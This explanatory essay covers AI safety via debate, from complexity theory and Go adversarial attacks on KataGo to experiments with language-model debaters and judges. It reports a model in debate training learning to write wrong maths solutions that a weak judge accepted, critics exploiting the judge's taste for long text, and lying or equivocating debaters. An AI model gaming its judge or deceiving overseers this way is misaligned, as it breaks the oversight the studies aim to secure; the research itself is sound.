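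The proofs also don't directly apply to the best way to play from an empty board, as Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledged for Go. Reisch's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a simple strategy for playing Hex from an empty board.

The theorems don't rule out solving a game on a board of one fixed size. In 2007, researchers completed a proof that checkers on the ordinary 8 by 8 board is a draw with best play. The work took 18 years and used a database of 39 trillion endgame positions.

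A program can play well even when nobody knows a winning strategy. In 2019 the program Mootwo beat the highest-rated Hex player on Little Golem, an online games site, although nobody had worked out a winning strategy for large boards. Until then, people had been stronger than programs on those boards. To win, a program only has to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponent, but even strong Go programs have lost to weak opponents.

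## Building a debate from a quantified formula

Hex needs no judge, because anyone can see when a chain of stones joins two sides. Most arguments have no such finish, so Irving and colleagues end theirs with a verdict. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. Alice and Bob take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
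4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names one winner.
5. Alice and Bob each train to maximise their own chance of winning.

A human judge might be told to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The debates are only for training, so afterwards users can take an answer from step 2 and skip the remaining steps.

Lying is harder when debaters must state their answers first. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. The two players saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only four pixels that the players revealed in turn. One player argued for the right digit and the other lied. The honest player won 85.2% of games when the liar had to name a digit at the start, but 59.7% when the liar didn't have to name one and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The classifier recognised 48.2% of the digits when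 shown four random pixels.

### Debating whether a formula is true

The simplest question for which one can prove who should win a debate is whether a given QBF is true. Alice answers yes and becomes the Existential player, and Bob answers no and becomes the Universal player. Each statement sets a block of neighbouring variables that share a quantifier, so it can be a single bit or, as in the midpoint game, a whole configuration. After the last statement, the judge evaluates the matrix on these values. Alice wins if it is true, and otherwise Bob wins. The honest debater, who defends the correct answer, always has a winning strategy, because the Existential player has one when the formula is true and the Universal player has one when it is false.

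Take the true formula from before:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)]

Alice says that x₁ is true. Bob says that x₂ is false, so the middle clause now depends on x₃. Alice says that x₃ is true. The judge finds a true literal in every clause and declares Alice the winner. If the last clause is changed to (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), Bob is the honest debater and wins by saying that x₂ is false.

These statements give no reasons, unlike those in the holiday debate about Bali and the passport, but in both debates a player may not switch answers once the opponent has disputed one. If Alice recommends Alaska, Bob replies with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Irving and colleagues say that Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska and Alice has abandoned the answer under dispute. Players of the formula game cannot break this rule, because nobody can reset a variable.

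In the formula game, one debater has to defend the wrong answer, because someone must set the variables for that side. The general procedure allows both debaters to defend the correct answer, and Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead them to do so.

### From no statements to polynomially many

The judge in the general case is a polynomial-time program H that reads a question q and the statements, and answers yes or no. Alice wants a yes and Bob wants a no. Irving and colleagues compare debates of different lengths with complexity classes and with ways of training AI systems:

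| Statements | What best play decides | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂ | games with two rounds |
| n, the same for every question | n alternating quantifiers, starting with ∃ | Σₙ | games with n rounds |
| polynomially many in the length of q | as many alternating quantifiers as statements | PSPACE | games with a variable number of rounds |

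With no statements, the judge has to answer alone, much as people in supervised learning have to know the right answers to supply them as examples. With one statement, Alice offers a certificate and the judge checks it. Similarly, people in reinforcement learning can score a result they could not have produced. With two or more statements, the debaters respond to each other, and each additional statement adds a quantifier.

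A debate over a QBF with 300 strictly alternating variables takes 300 statements, so deciding every QBF requires the last row. Nobody has ruled out that P equals PSPACE, so debate is not known to decide anything that a polynomial-time judge couldn't decide alone.

### The theorem and its proof

A problem is in PSPACE exactly when it has a debate with a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial-length transcript, in which both debaters see every statement and the honest debater can always win. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has such a debate, but they do not prove the converse.

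Suppose first that a problem is in PSPACE. The midpoint construction translates any question q into a QBF that is true exactly when the answer to q is yes. The translation takes polynomial time, so the judge can carry it out without trusting either debater. Alice and Bob then debate the QBF, and the honest debater has a winning strategy.

For the converse, suppose that a debate with polynomial-length transcripts decides the problem. The recursive algorithm for QBFs can find the winner under best play if it treats Alice's bits as existential variables and Bob's as universal ones, and runs the judge's program where it would otherwise evaluate the matrix. The judge runs in polynomial time, so it adds only polynomial memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, whichever polynomial-time judge the debate uses.

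The theorem allows a different judge for each problem. A human judge already has a way of deciding, and the theorem does not establish which problems debates before that person would settle. Irving and colleagues describe the results as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that in theory the limit is the strength of the models and the ability to train them, rather than the supervisor's ability to check answers directly.

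### Debates in complexity theory before 2018

Both halves of the theorem are much older than the proposal. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined alternating machines, which generalise the nondeterministic machines used to define NP. Each configuration with several possible next steps is either existential or universal. An existential configuration leads to acceptance if at least one of the next steps does, and a universal one if all of them do. The machine can be pictured as a process that starts a copy of itself for every option, waits for the copies' answers, and combines them with OR if the configuration is existential or AND if it is universal.

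An alternating machine that runs in polynomial time is effectively a debate. Its existential choices are Alice's statements, its universal choices are Bob's, and its remaining calculation is the judge's. Chandra and colleagues proved that these machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. They turned a computation with s bits of memory into an alternating one of about s² steps by guessing midpoints, and for the converse they searched the tree of choices while storing only the current position. They also proved that machines with a fixed limit on switches between the two kinds of choice match the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, so their results cover the whole table above.

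An alternating machine limited to polynomial memory instead of polynomial time solves exactly the problems in EXPTIME. This fits the results for chess and for Go with the basic ko rule. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) credits the 1981 paper with introducing, in different terms, the study of arguments between computationally unlimited debaters before a polynomial-time judge.

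A single debater is enough if the judge may toss coins. Complexity theorists proved around 1990 that a polynomial-time judge who asks one untrusted party random questions can verify any answer to a problem in PSPACE, with a small chance of error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) argues that a second debater is useful because these methods need a mathematically exact definition of the task. The theorem fails when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement, whose inner workings nobody can write down. Two competing debaters still make efficient checking possible in that case.

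In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing debaters who talk to the judge in private. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) summarises their results. If the judge asks each debater one question and gets one answer, the debates decide exactly PSPACE, but if the private exchanges can go on for polynomially many turns, they decide all of EXPTIME. Privacy adds power, assuming that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE. A debater who cannot see the opponent's messages may have no strategy that is certain to win, as in the number-matching game with a secret choice, and these debates give the right verdict only with high probability.

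### Checking a debate at random places

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagined a voter who catches only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that a few bits are enough to judge the debate if the candidates use the right format. For a question of length n, the judge tosses a number of coins proportional to log n and uses them to choose which bits to read. The number of bits read is the same for every n. Such debates can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. If the answer is yes and Alice, who argues for yes, plays well, the judge is always right. If the answer is no and Bob, who argues for no, plays well, the judge errs at most half the time, and repeating the check reduces the error.

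The format lets the judge detect stalling. Suppose Alice defends a false formula against an honest Bob. The matrix would be false on any complete play, so Alice has to avoid finishing one. But in each round, the player to move must write out a tree of replies to all the challenges so far, and an honest player's later trees contain the earlier ones. The judge reads the last tree from each side. If the two trees share a complete play, the judge evaluates the matrix on it. Otherwise the judge picks one of Alice's earlier rounds at random, together with Bob's round just before it, and looks for replies that are missing or have changed. With 100 variables and 1,983 rounds, the judge chooses among 990 such pairs. Alice escapes detection in at most 99 of them, so her chance of escaping is at most 10%.

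At this stage the judge still reads entire rounds. To let the judge read only a few bits, the players write their rounds in an error-correcting code, which spreads each part of a message over the whole encoded text. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker later shortened the transcripts to roughly the size of the circuit that judges the ordinary debate.

Condon and colleagues note that without coin tosses, a judge who reads a fixed number of bits can decide only the problems in P. They also used their theorem to show that, for formulas with three literals per clause, it is PSPACE-hard to estimate, within some constant factor, how many clauses the Existential player can guarantee to make true.

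### How little the judge has to read without coins

Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, so the judge can read the whole question without adding to the count. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses a stricter measure, the debate query complexity of a problem, which is the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge who uses no randomness must read to decide correctly. The debaters may write as much as they like.

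The saving comes from making the debaters do the judge's work. One can write the judge's computation as a circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates in which each gate computes one bit from at most two others. Once the ordinary debate is over, Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to a single gate. He wins if its value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if it is the final gate and its value is false. Otherwise Alice wins. (In the paper the debater arguing for "no" writes out the gates, but the protocol works equally well with the sides exchanged.)

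If Alice won the ordinary debate, she can write the correct values, and Bob has nothing to point to. If she lost, the correct value of the final gate is "false". If she writes "false" there, Bob can point to that gate. If she writes "true", at least one gate must have a value that doesn't follow from its inputs, because otherwise every value would be correct. Bob can then point to a gate with such a value.

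The matrix of the worked formula needs seven gates: three ORs, two ANDs and two NOTs. Suppose Alice mistakenly sets x₃ false after Bob sets x₂ false, so the middle clause fails. She might write that x₂ ∨ x₃ is true. Bob then points to that gate, and the judge reads "true" for the gate and "false" for both inputs. If she instead gives the right value there and lies about the next AND, Bob points to the AND.

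For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits, rounded up, to learn which gate Bob chose. Three more bits give the value of the gate and its inputs. Seven gates therefore cost 3 + 3 = 6 bits, which is more than the three bits of the play. For a formula this small, the judge would do better to read the play and evaluate the matrix. The advantage appears as formulas grow:

| Judge's task | Gates | Bits read |
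|---|---|---|
| the worked formula, whose play has 3 bits | 7 | 6 |
| 400 clauses of three literals, whose play has 100 bits | at most 1,299 | 14 |
| a computation with a million gates | 1,000,000 | 23 |
| a computation with a trillion gates | 10¹² | 43 |

Doubling the circuit adds one bit. The price is a longer transcript, because Alice has to write a value for every gate.

For shallow circuits, the debaters can instead walk down from the final gate as in Hintikka's game, with Bob choosing the branch at each AND and Alice at each OR. The judge reads one bit per level and then one variable, which is at most four bits for the worked formula.

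No protocol can reduce the number of bits the judge reads much below log₂ n for an input of n bits. If the judge reads ℓ bits and chooses each position based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions it might read. Whether a string contains an odd number of ones depends on every bit, so all n positions must be among them, and ℓ must be more than log₂ n. For a million bits, ℓ must be at least 20. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most about three bits if it may err no more than a third of the time.

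*Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that a million-bit question takes around 20 queries however hard the problem is, but that figure is the lower bound. The actual number depends on the judge's circuit, and a circuit with n² gates would require the judge to query 43 bits.

Proving that a problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because it would show that the problem's circuits need at least 8n gates. With fewer gates, the gate-checking protocol would decide the problem with fewer bits. The paper puts the best known lower bound for such problems at about 5n gates.

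The paper's main theorem is that debates in which the judge reads at most a constant times log n bits decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" stands for advice, an extra string of polynomial length that the algorithm receives along with its input. The advice can depend only on the length of the input, and it need not be computable. For instance, one bit of advice for each n could record whether the nth computer program ever halts, which no algorithm can work out in general.

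The proof that every problem in PSPACE/poly has such a debate starts with an ordinary debate judged by a polynomial-size circuit and adds the gate-checking step. If the circuit has nᵏ gates, the judge reads about k log₂ n + 3 bits.

Conversely, a judge who reads a log₂ n bits can look at fewer than nᵃ positions across all possible debates. The debaters can skip every round that contains none of these positions by imagining an arbitrary message from the opponent and playing on, so the debate becomes polynomially long. The judge's rule for what to read next and whom to declare the winner fits in a table of polynomial size. This table serves as the advice, which is necessary because the definition allows a different rule for each length n and does not require a single program to produce them all. The search that decides ordinary debates in polynomial memory can then use the table to find the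 winner.

### What debate inherits from the game

If both debaters play as well as possible and the judge applies the right test without mistakes, debate takes over several useful properties of the formula game:

- The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by helping the other. Irving and colleagues point out that developers can therefore use self-play, the method of training a program against copies of itself that worked for Go and chess.
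- One line of play stands in for the whole tree. A hundred one-bit statements allow 2¹⁰⁰ different debates, about 10³⁰, and the judge reads one.
- One flaw is enough. If the matrix is an AND of clauses, Bob needs only a single false clause, however many of the others Alice has satisfied. Irving and colleagues contrast this with debating competitions, which penalise speakers who leave any of their opponents' arguments unanswered.
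- The final check is cheap. Two strong programs can settle who wins a Go position by playing it out, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

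## What one finished game shows about the claim

A QBF is true if the Existential player has a winning strategy, but a judge who watches a debate sees only one play. Irving and colleagues accept that the full reason for a correct answer may be the entire tree of possible debates, which nobody could read. They argue that a single path is still evidence about the whole tree if strong enough opponents chose it. In the same way, one game of Go between strong players is evidence about the best moves.

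Suppose Alice defends a claim and beats Bob. Her win proves the claim if Bob would certainly have beaten her had it been false, and it proves nothing if she would have won either way. Inferring the claim from her win therefore requires a premise about how reliably Bob defeats false claims. Irving and colleagues state a more general premise, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where it holds.

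They also remark that an amateur can guess which of two professionals is better by watching one game. This is true, but it makes the position harder to judge from the result, which can reflect either the position or the players' skill. To learn about the position, the observer must already know something about the players.

### How errors weaken the evidence

The false formula from earlier shows the effect of a single error:

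∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)]

On the false formula, the Universal player wins by setting x₂ false. If he chooses by coin toss instead, the Existential player wins half the time, whatever she does. On the true formula, whose last clause is ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, she wins every time if she follows her strategy. An observer who thinks the two formulas equally likely, and then sees her win, should put the chance that the formula is the true one at two thirds. If the Universal player missed the right move only 5% of the time, that chance would be 95%. It also depends on how plausible the claim was at the start. If the claim had one chance in a hundred of being true, and he still missed the right move 5% of the time, a win for her would raise the chance to only 17%.

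He has to get one move right in that formula, but many in a long debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest debater must find 20 replies, has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, and loses after any miss. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a debater who is right and finds 95% of the replies still loses nearly two debates in three. To win 95% of the debates, the honest debater could miss only about one reply in 390.

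| Assumption | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|
| 5% of replies missed, every miss fatal | 36% |
| 1% of replies missed, every miss fatal | 82% |
| 5% missed, but half the misses repaired in time | 60% |
| 5% missed, and the dishonest debater also errs | 58% |

A debater can repair an earlier mistake if the rules allow an objection in the fifth turn that should have come in the third. Repair is harder under the rule that nobody may switch answers under dispute, and in the formula game, where players cannot change a variable once they have set it.

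The last row assumes that a miss gives the winning position to the dishonest debater, who then has a 5% chance per turn of giving it back. The dishonest debater moves last in each of the 20 rounds. Allowing errors on both sides helps the honest debater, but it makes the result less informative as the debate gets longer. With many more rounds, the honest debater's chance of winning settles at about 51%, and the outcome has almost nothing to do with who was right at the start.

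### Go programs that lose to weak players

Those figures are based on the assumption that errors happen by chance. An opponent who knows which positions a player misjudges can steer every game to one of them, and then the average error rate is a poor predictor of who will win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversaries, to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the adversaries won more than 97% of their games while KataGo played at superhuman settings. According to the paper's conference version, the adversaries lose even to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The attack still won more often than not when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

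Each adversary learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, and its own search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger. Human experts can use this method without a computer, and it also works against other strong Go programs.

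Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added hand-made positions of this kind to its training. The original adversary then never won, but after further training it won 92% of its games, using 8% as much computing as the defence. Against KataGo's strongest network of May 2024, another adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
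- Tseng and colleagues put a program through nine rounds of training against ever newer adversaries. It learned to beat all the earlier ones. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing, then won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move.
- They trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the older design was to blame. Ring attacks beat it too.

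They suspect that self-play, the training method also proposed for debate, is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength may stop exploring.

KataGo has continued training since those tests. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, the human plays messy moves, the program follows along, and the program can lose even with a nine-stone head start. Ke's remark agrees with the earlier experiments, but it is not a measured win rate.

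A month before, the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo had beaten KataGo in a three-game match with a head start of two stones. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) values the two stones at about 17 points, so Shin very probably held a winning position at the start of every game. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reports that he lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, won the second by four and a half points, and won the third by eleven and a half. Someone who saw only the first game would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the starting position. Even three games are weak evidence, since three tosses of a fair coin split two to one three times out of four. The conditions also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

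### Pixels, and who moves first

In Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters made very few errors. They chose their pixels by a search that ran 10,000 trial continuations per move and had direct access to the judge, an image classifier. The liar also had nine tries at each image, one for each wrong digit, and won if any succeeded. The results therefore depended almost entirely on the judge's errors and the rules.

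Showing six pixels instead of four raised the classifier's accuracy on random pixels from 48.2% to 59.4%, and the honest player's win rate against a liar who had to name a digit first from 85.2% to 88.9%. Both win rates are averages over who revealed the first pixel:

| Pixels | First to reveal | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
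| 4 | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Moving second is an advantage. With four pixels and no commitment, changing who moved first shifted the honest player's win rate by 17 percentage points, although the truth about each image was the same. Commitment cut the effect to about three points.

Most of the lies that still succeeded claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels. That rule stops an honest player from refuting an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have ink. On such images the liar may have a winning strategy, in which case perfect play by both sides would still give the wrong answer.

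### Debates between language models

In text debates, no search comes close to perfect play, and the judge is a person or a weaker model. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer with no opponent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges were 507 non-experts, spread over five versions of the experiment, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, there was no real change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

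The gain is smaller than it looks, because judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved, from 41.3% to about 50%. After debates between two of the strongest models then available, the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten, so any one verdict from such a judge is weak evidence.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction in an experiment on COVID-19 claims. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5% against 70.1%.

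Carro and colleagues found no such advantage for model judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, a borderline change that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All three read the same debates, so the difference lies in the judges.

All these debaters came from a single model, so the results don't show whether stronger debaters help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared five pairings of a debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. The baseline was a proposer who defended the solution alone. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings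 and did nothing in the other two. (The score averages how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions.)

In all five pairings the debater solved more problems than the judge, so that advantage alone was not enough to make debate help. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judges checked far less once they had a critic to listen to. As Elasky and colleagues say, five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

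In the experiment, removing the rebuttals made no difference. The whole gain came from the critic's opening statement, so the result supports a debate of two statements but not the long alternation that the PSPACE theorem depends on.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) directly studies the separate question of what happens when debaters train to win. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and the same model, as critic, argued that they were wrong. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge and stayed fixed throughout. In the baseline, which had no critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its scores rose. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared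 with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The judge did not become more accurate as the debaters got stronger, but it stopped getting worse.

This depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge preferred long texts, so its wins gave no evidence about the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that such training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. With limits of up to 150 words the game stayed balanced, but critics sometimes could not say enough. An extra round, in which the solver answered the critic, made up for a weaker judge, which suggests that rebuttals may matter more in training than Elasky and colleagues found in testing.

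Older experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues are consistent with this. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, and in that setting more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly.

### Getting more out of several plays

Swapping sides and playing again helps to show whether a win came from the position or from the players' skill. Suppose one player never errs and the other, as Universal player, sets x₂ by tossing a coin. On the false formula, the claim wins half the time when the careless player attacks it and never when the careful player does, so it cannot win both games. If both players are careless, it wins both a quarter of the time. Carro and colleagues also showed every debate in both orders, because judges tend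 to favour arguments in a particular place in the transcript. That removes a bias in the judge but doesn't correct for differences in the debaters' skill. When both debaters are copies of one model, swapping their sides changes nothing.

Repeating the debate helps only if the honest side wins more than half the time. In the invented example, the honest side must make 20 replies, and any miss loses the debate. If it misses 1% of replies, it wins 82% of single debates and the majority of three debates 91% of the time. If it misses 5%, it wins only 36% of single debates and the majority of three 29% of the time, so more debates make the wrong answer look more certain. These figures also assume that errors are independent, whereas KataGo could lose nearly every one of a hundred games to the same ring attack.

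Several judges can correct one another in the same way, under the same condition. Carro and colleagues combined human judges' verdicts after a debate in a vote weighted by each judge's confidence. This gave 65.3% accuracy, the best result in their human experiments. Going from three to seven language-model judges brought no significant gain, and making three copies of one model reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, and in discussion the minority gave way to the majority whether or not the majority was right.

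A judge's confidence alone gives some indication of whether the verdict is right. Human judges who reported at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same pool. However, accepting only confident verdicts leaves many debates without a usable one.

Using the same model for both debaters is an easy way to match their strength, but it doesn't make their tasks equally hard. The long-winded critic beat a copy of itself on almost every problem. Equal players can also share a blind spot, which their games will never reveal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss the possibility that some false arguments have flaws an honest debater cannot find with any feasible amount of work, however well matched the two sides are.

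A more direct test is to look for an opponent who wins. Irving and colleagues set the right standard for their experiments, which is that honesty is the best strategy if the honest player beats any liar. Nobody can try every liar, but one can freeze the honest debater, train a liar against it, and record how much computing the liar needed before it began to win. Tseng and colleagues measured Go programs this way. After nine rounds, their program had beaten every opponent so far. Such a program may still lose to the next opponent, even one trained with a small fraction of the computing used to train the program itself.

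## Checking a real argument against the conditions of the game

Even between two flawless debaters, a win proves a claim only if the argument meets the conditions of the formula game. In that game, every variable keeps its value, no new moves can be added, both players see everything, nothing happens by chance, one false clause decides the result, every formula is either true or false, and the judge applies the right test. A real argument can fail to meet any of these conditions, so each is worth checking before trusting the winner.

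### 1. Words keep their meaning and moves stay made

In the formula game, a variable has the same value in every clause. If the Existential player could treat x as true in one clause and false in the next, she would win on the false formula ∃x (x ∧ ¬x).

A word with two meanings gives a debater the same freedom. *Writeup*, a 2020 account of debate experiments at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes an argument about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. One debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater can defend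 whichever step the opponent attacks by choosing the meaning that makes that step correct.

One can detect a shift in a word's meaning by writing down what the word has to mean in each reply and comparing them. Honest debaters who tried to explain such a shift to a judge in about 250 characters did not reliably succeed.

Barnes and colleagues therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what has happened since, so it can't fit its answer to the attack. If the copy defines "the iceberg" as only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the definition includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

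In theory, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, because the players can argue about configurations too long to write out. In the midpoint game without cross-examination, the Existential player has to write out each midpoint. If a configuration is too long for the transcript, she can only describe it vaguely, and her description may fit both a configuration that the program can reach from the start and a different one that leads to the end. With cross-examination, the Universal player can hold her to one configuration by asking copies of her for single bits.

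The remedy has weaknesses. A debater may give evasive answers. The copies must also agree with one another while staying unpredictable to an opponent who is another copy, and Barnes and colleagues suspect that this game has no stable pair of strategies. Nobody can copy a human debater, so they suggest giving each one a partner who waits outside. The partner later reads the debate up to the disputed statement and says what it meant, and the partner's explanation should match the debater's.

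Courts can hold the parties to their earlier words. In 1977 New Hampshire and Maine agreed that "Middle of the River" in a 1740 royal decree meant the middle of the main shipping channel. In 2000 New Hampshire claimed that the border ran along the Maine shore, which would have given it all of Portsmouth Harbor. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that New Hampshire could not reverse a position from which it had already benefited. The Court could hold New Hampshire to the definition because the two states had put it in writing, but most arguments leave no such record.

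### 2. The moves are known and the argument ends

The prefix of a formula lists every move in advance, so a player who can answer all of the opponent's moves is sure to win. But in science, someone may later think of an objection that nobody could have made at the time.

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the Earth's loss of heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 million and 400 million years old. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that the Earth could be far older if heat moved through its interior more easily than Kelvin had assumed. Radioactivity, which heats the interior, was unknown until 1896. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so Kelvin's estimate would have been wrong even if he had won the argument against every opponent in 1862.

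A judge who is still changing sides at the end of a debate is a sign of trouble. Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, since the last statements should no longer change it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) analysed debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict, and reports that the judge had ended the debate after a single round in a quarter of them and immediately after switching sides in 8%.

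Fixing the length in advance prevents both mistakes, but some questions need more time than the limit allows. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is one of these. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game, and the debate may last 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to settle. She and Bob play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question can be settled in time. Otherwise, Alice has justified not knowing the answer. The contest over whether 100 moves are enough is a finite game without draws, so one of them has a winning strategy.

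They also give an example in which ignorance is the best available verdict. A game has the value 5, one player claims that the value is at most 4, and the debate may last only two moves. The opponent, who wants a high value, can steer into a line of play that takes more than two moves to finish. The claimant can avoid that line only by accepting an outcome of 10, which is worse, so two moves can't settle the claim.

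It is difficult to reward debaters for admitting ignorance only when they should. If a clever debater can always argue successfully that nobody knows anything for certain, debate is useless. Developers would notice that fault, but they might not notice the opposite one, in which Alice confidently answers questions that are too hard and Bob can't show that she should have admitted ignorance.

### 3. Both sides can see the same facts

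In the number-matching game, neither player had a winning strategy because one choice was secret. Irving and colleagues make the same point when they say that debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

In 1999 an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. A prosecution pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results that suggested an infection in the second child. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, after the results came to light. The defence could not have made up for the missing results at trial by arguing better.

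This condition fails when a dispute depends on a fact that only one side can look up, or that nobody involved can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on general-knowledge questions in which a language model gave the wrong verdict. In one, the judge could not decide without verified information from outside the debate.

The best remedy is to let the judge see the source. Irving and colleagues propose letting debaters reveal small parts of a document or picture too large for the judge to read, provided the parts are genuine. Courts likewise require disclosure. This depends on whoever holds the evidence recognising its importance and handing it over, and genuine parts can still mislead, as the bright pixels did in the experiment with handwritten digits.

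### 4. Nothing depends on chance

Suppose the Existential player sets x, a coin toss sets y, and she wins if they match. She wins half the time whichever value she picks. Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1985 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a player can win such a game against chance more than half the time. Replacing the opponent with coin tosses leaves the problem as hard as before, but a single win is weaker evidence of who had the better side, because that player can lose through bad luck.

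Chance also makes a dishonest debater harder to catch. In the midpoint game, a false claim about a deterministic program always contains an impossible step. But suppose Alice presents 100 heads in a row as a typical result of 100 coin tosses. Any single toss could have come up heads, so Bob finds no impossible step, even though the chance of the whole run is about one in 10³⁰.

At the Clark trial, an expert witness put the chance of two cot deaths (sudden unexplained deaths of infants) in such a family at one in 73 million. He had squared an estimate of one in 8,543 for a single death. Squaring is correct only if the deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. The easiest way to spot this mistake is to ask what justifies multiplying the numbers. The figure also does not account for how rarely parents murder two children.

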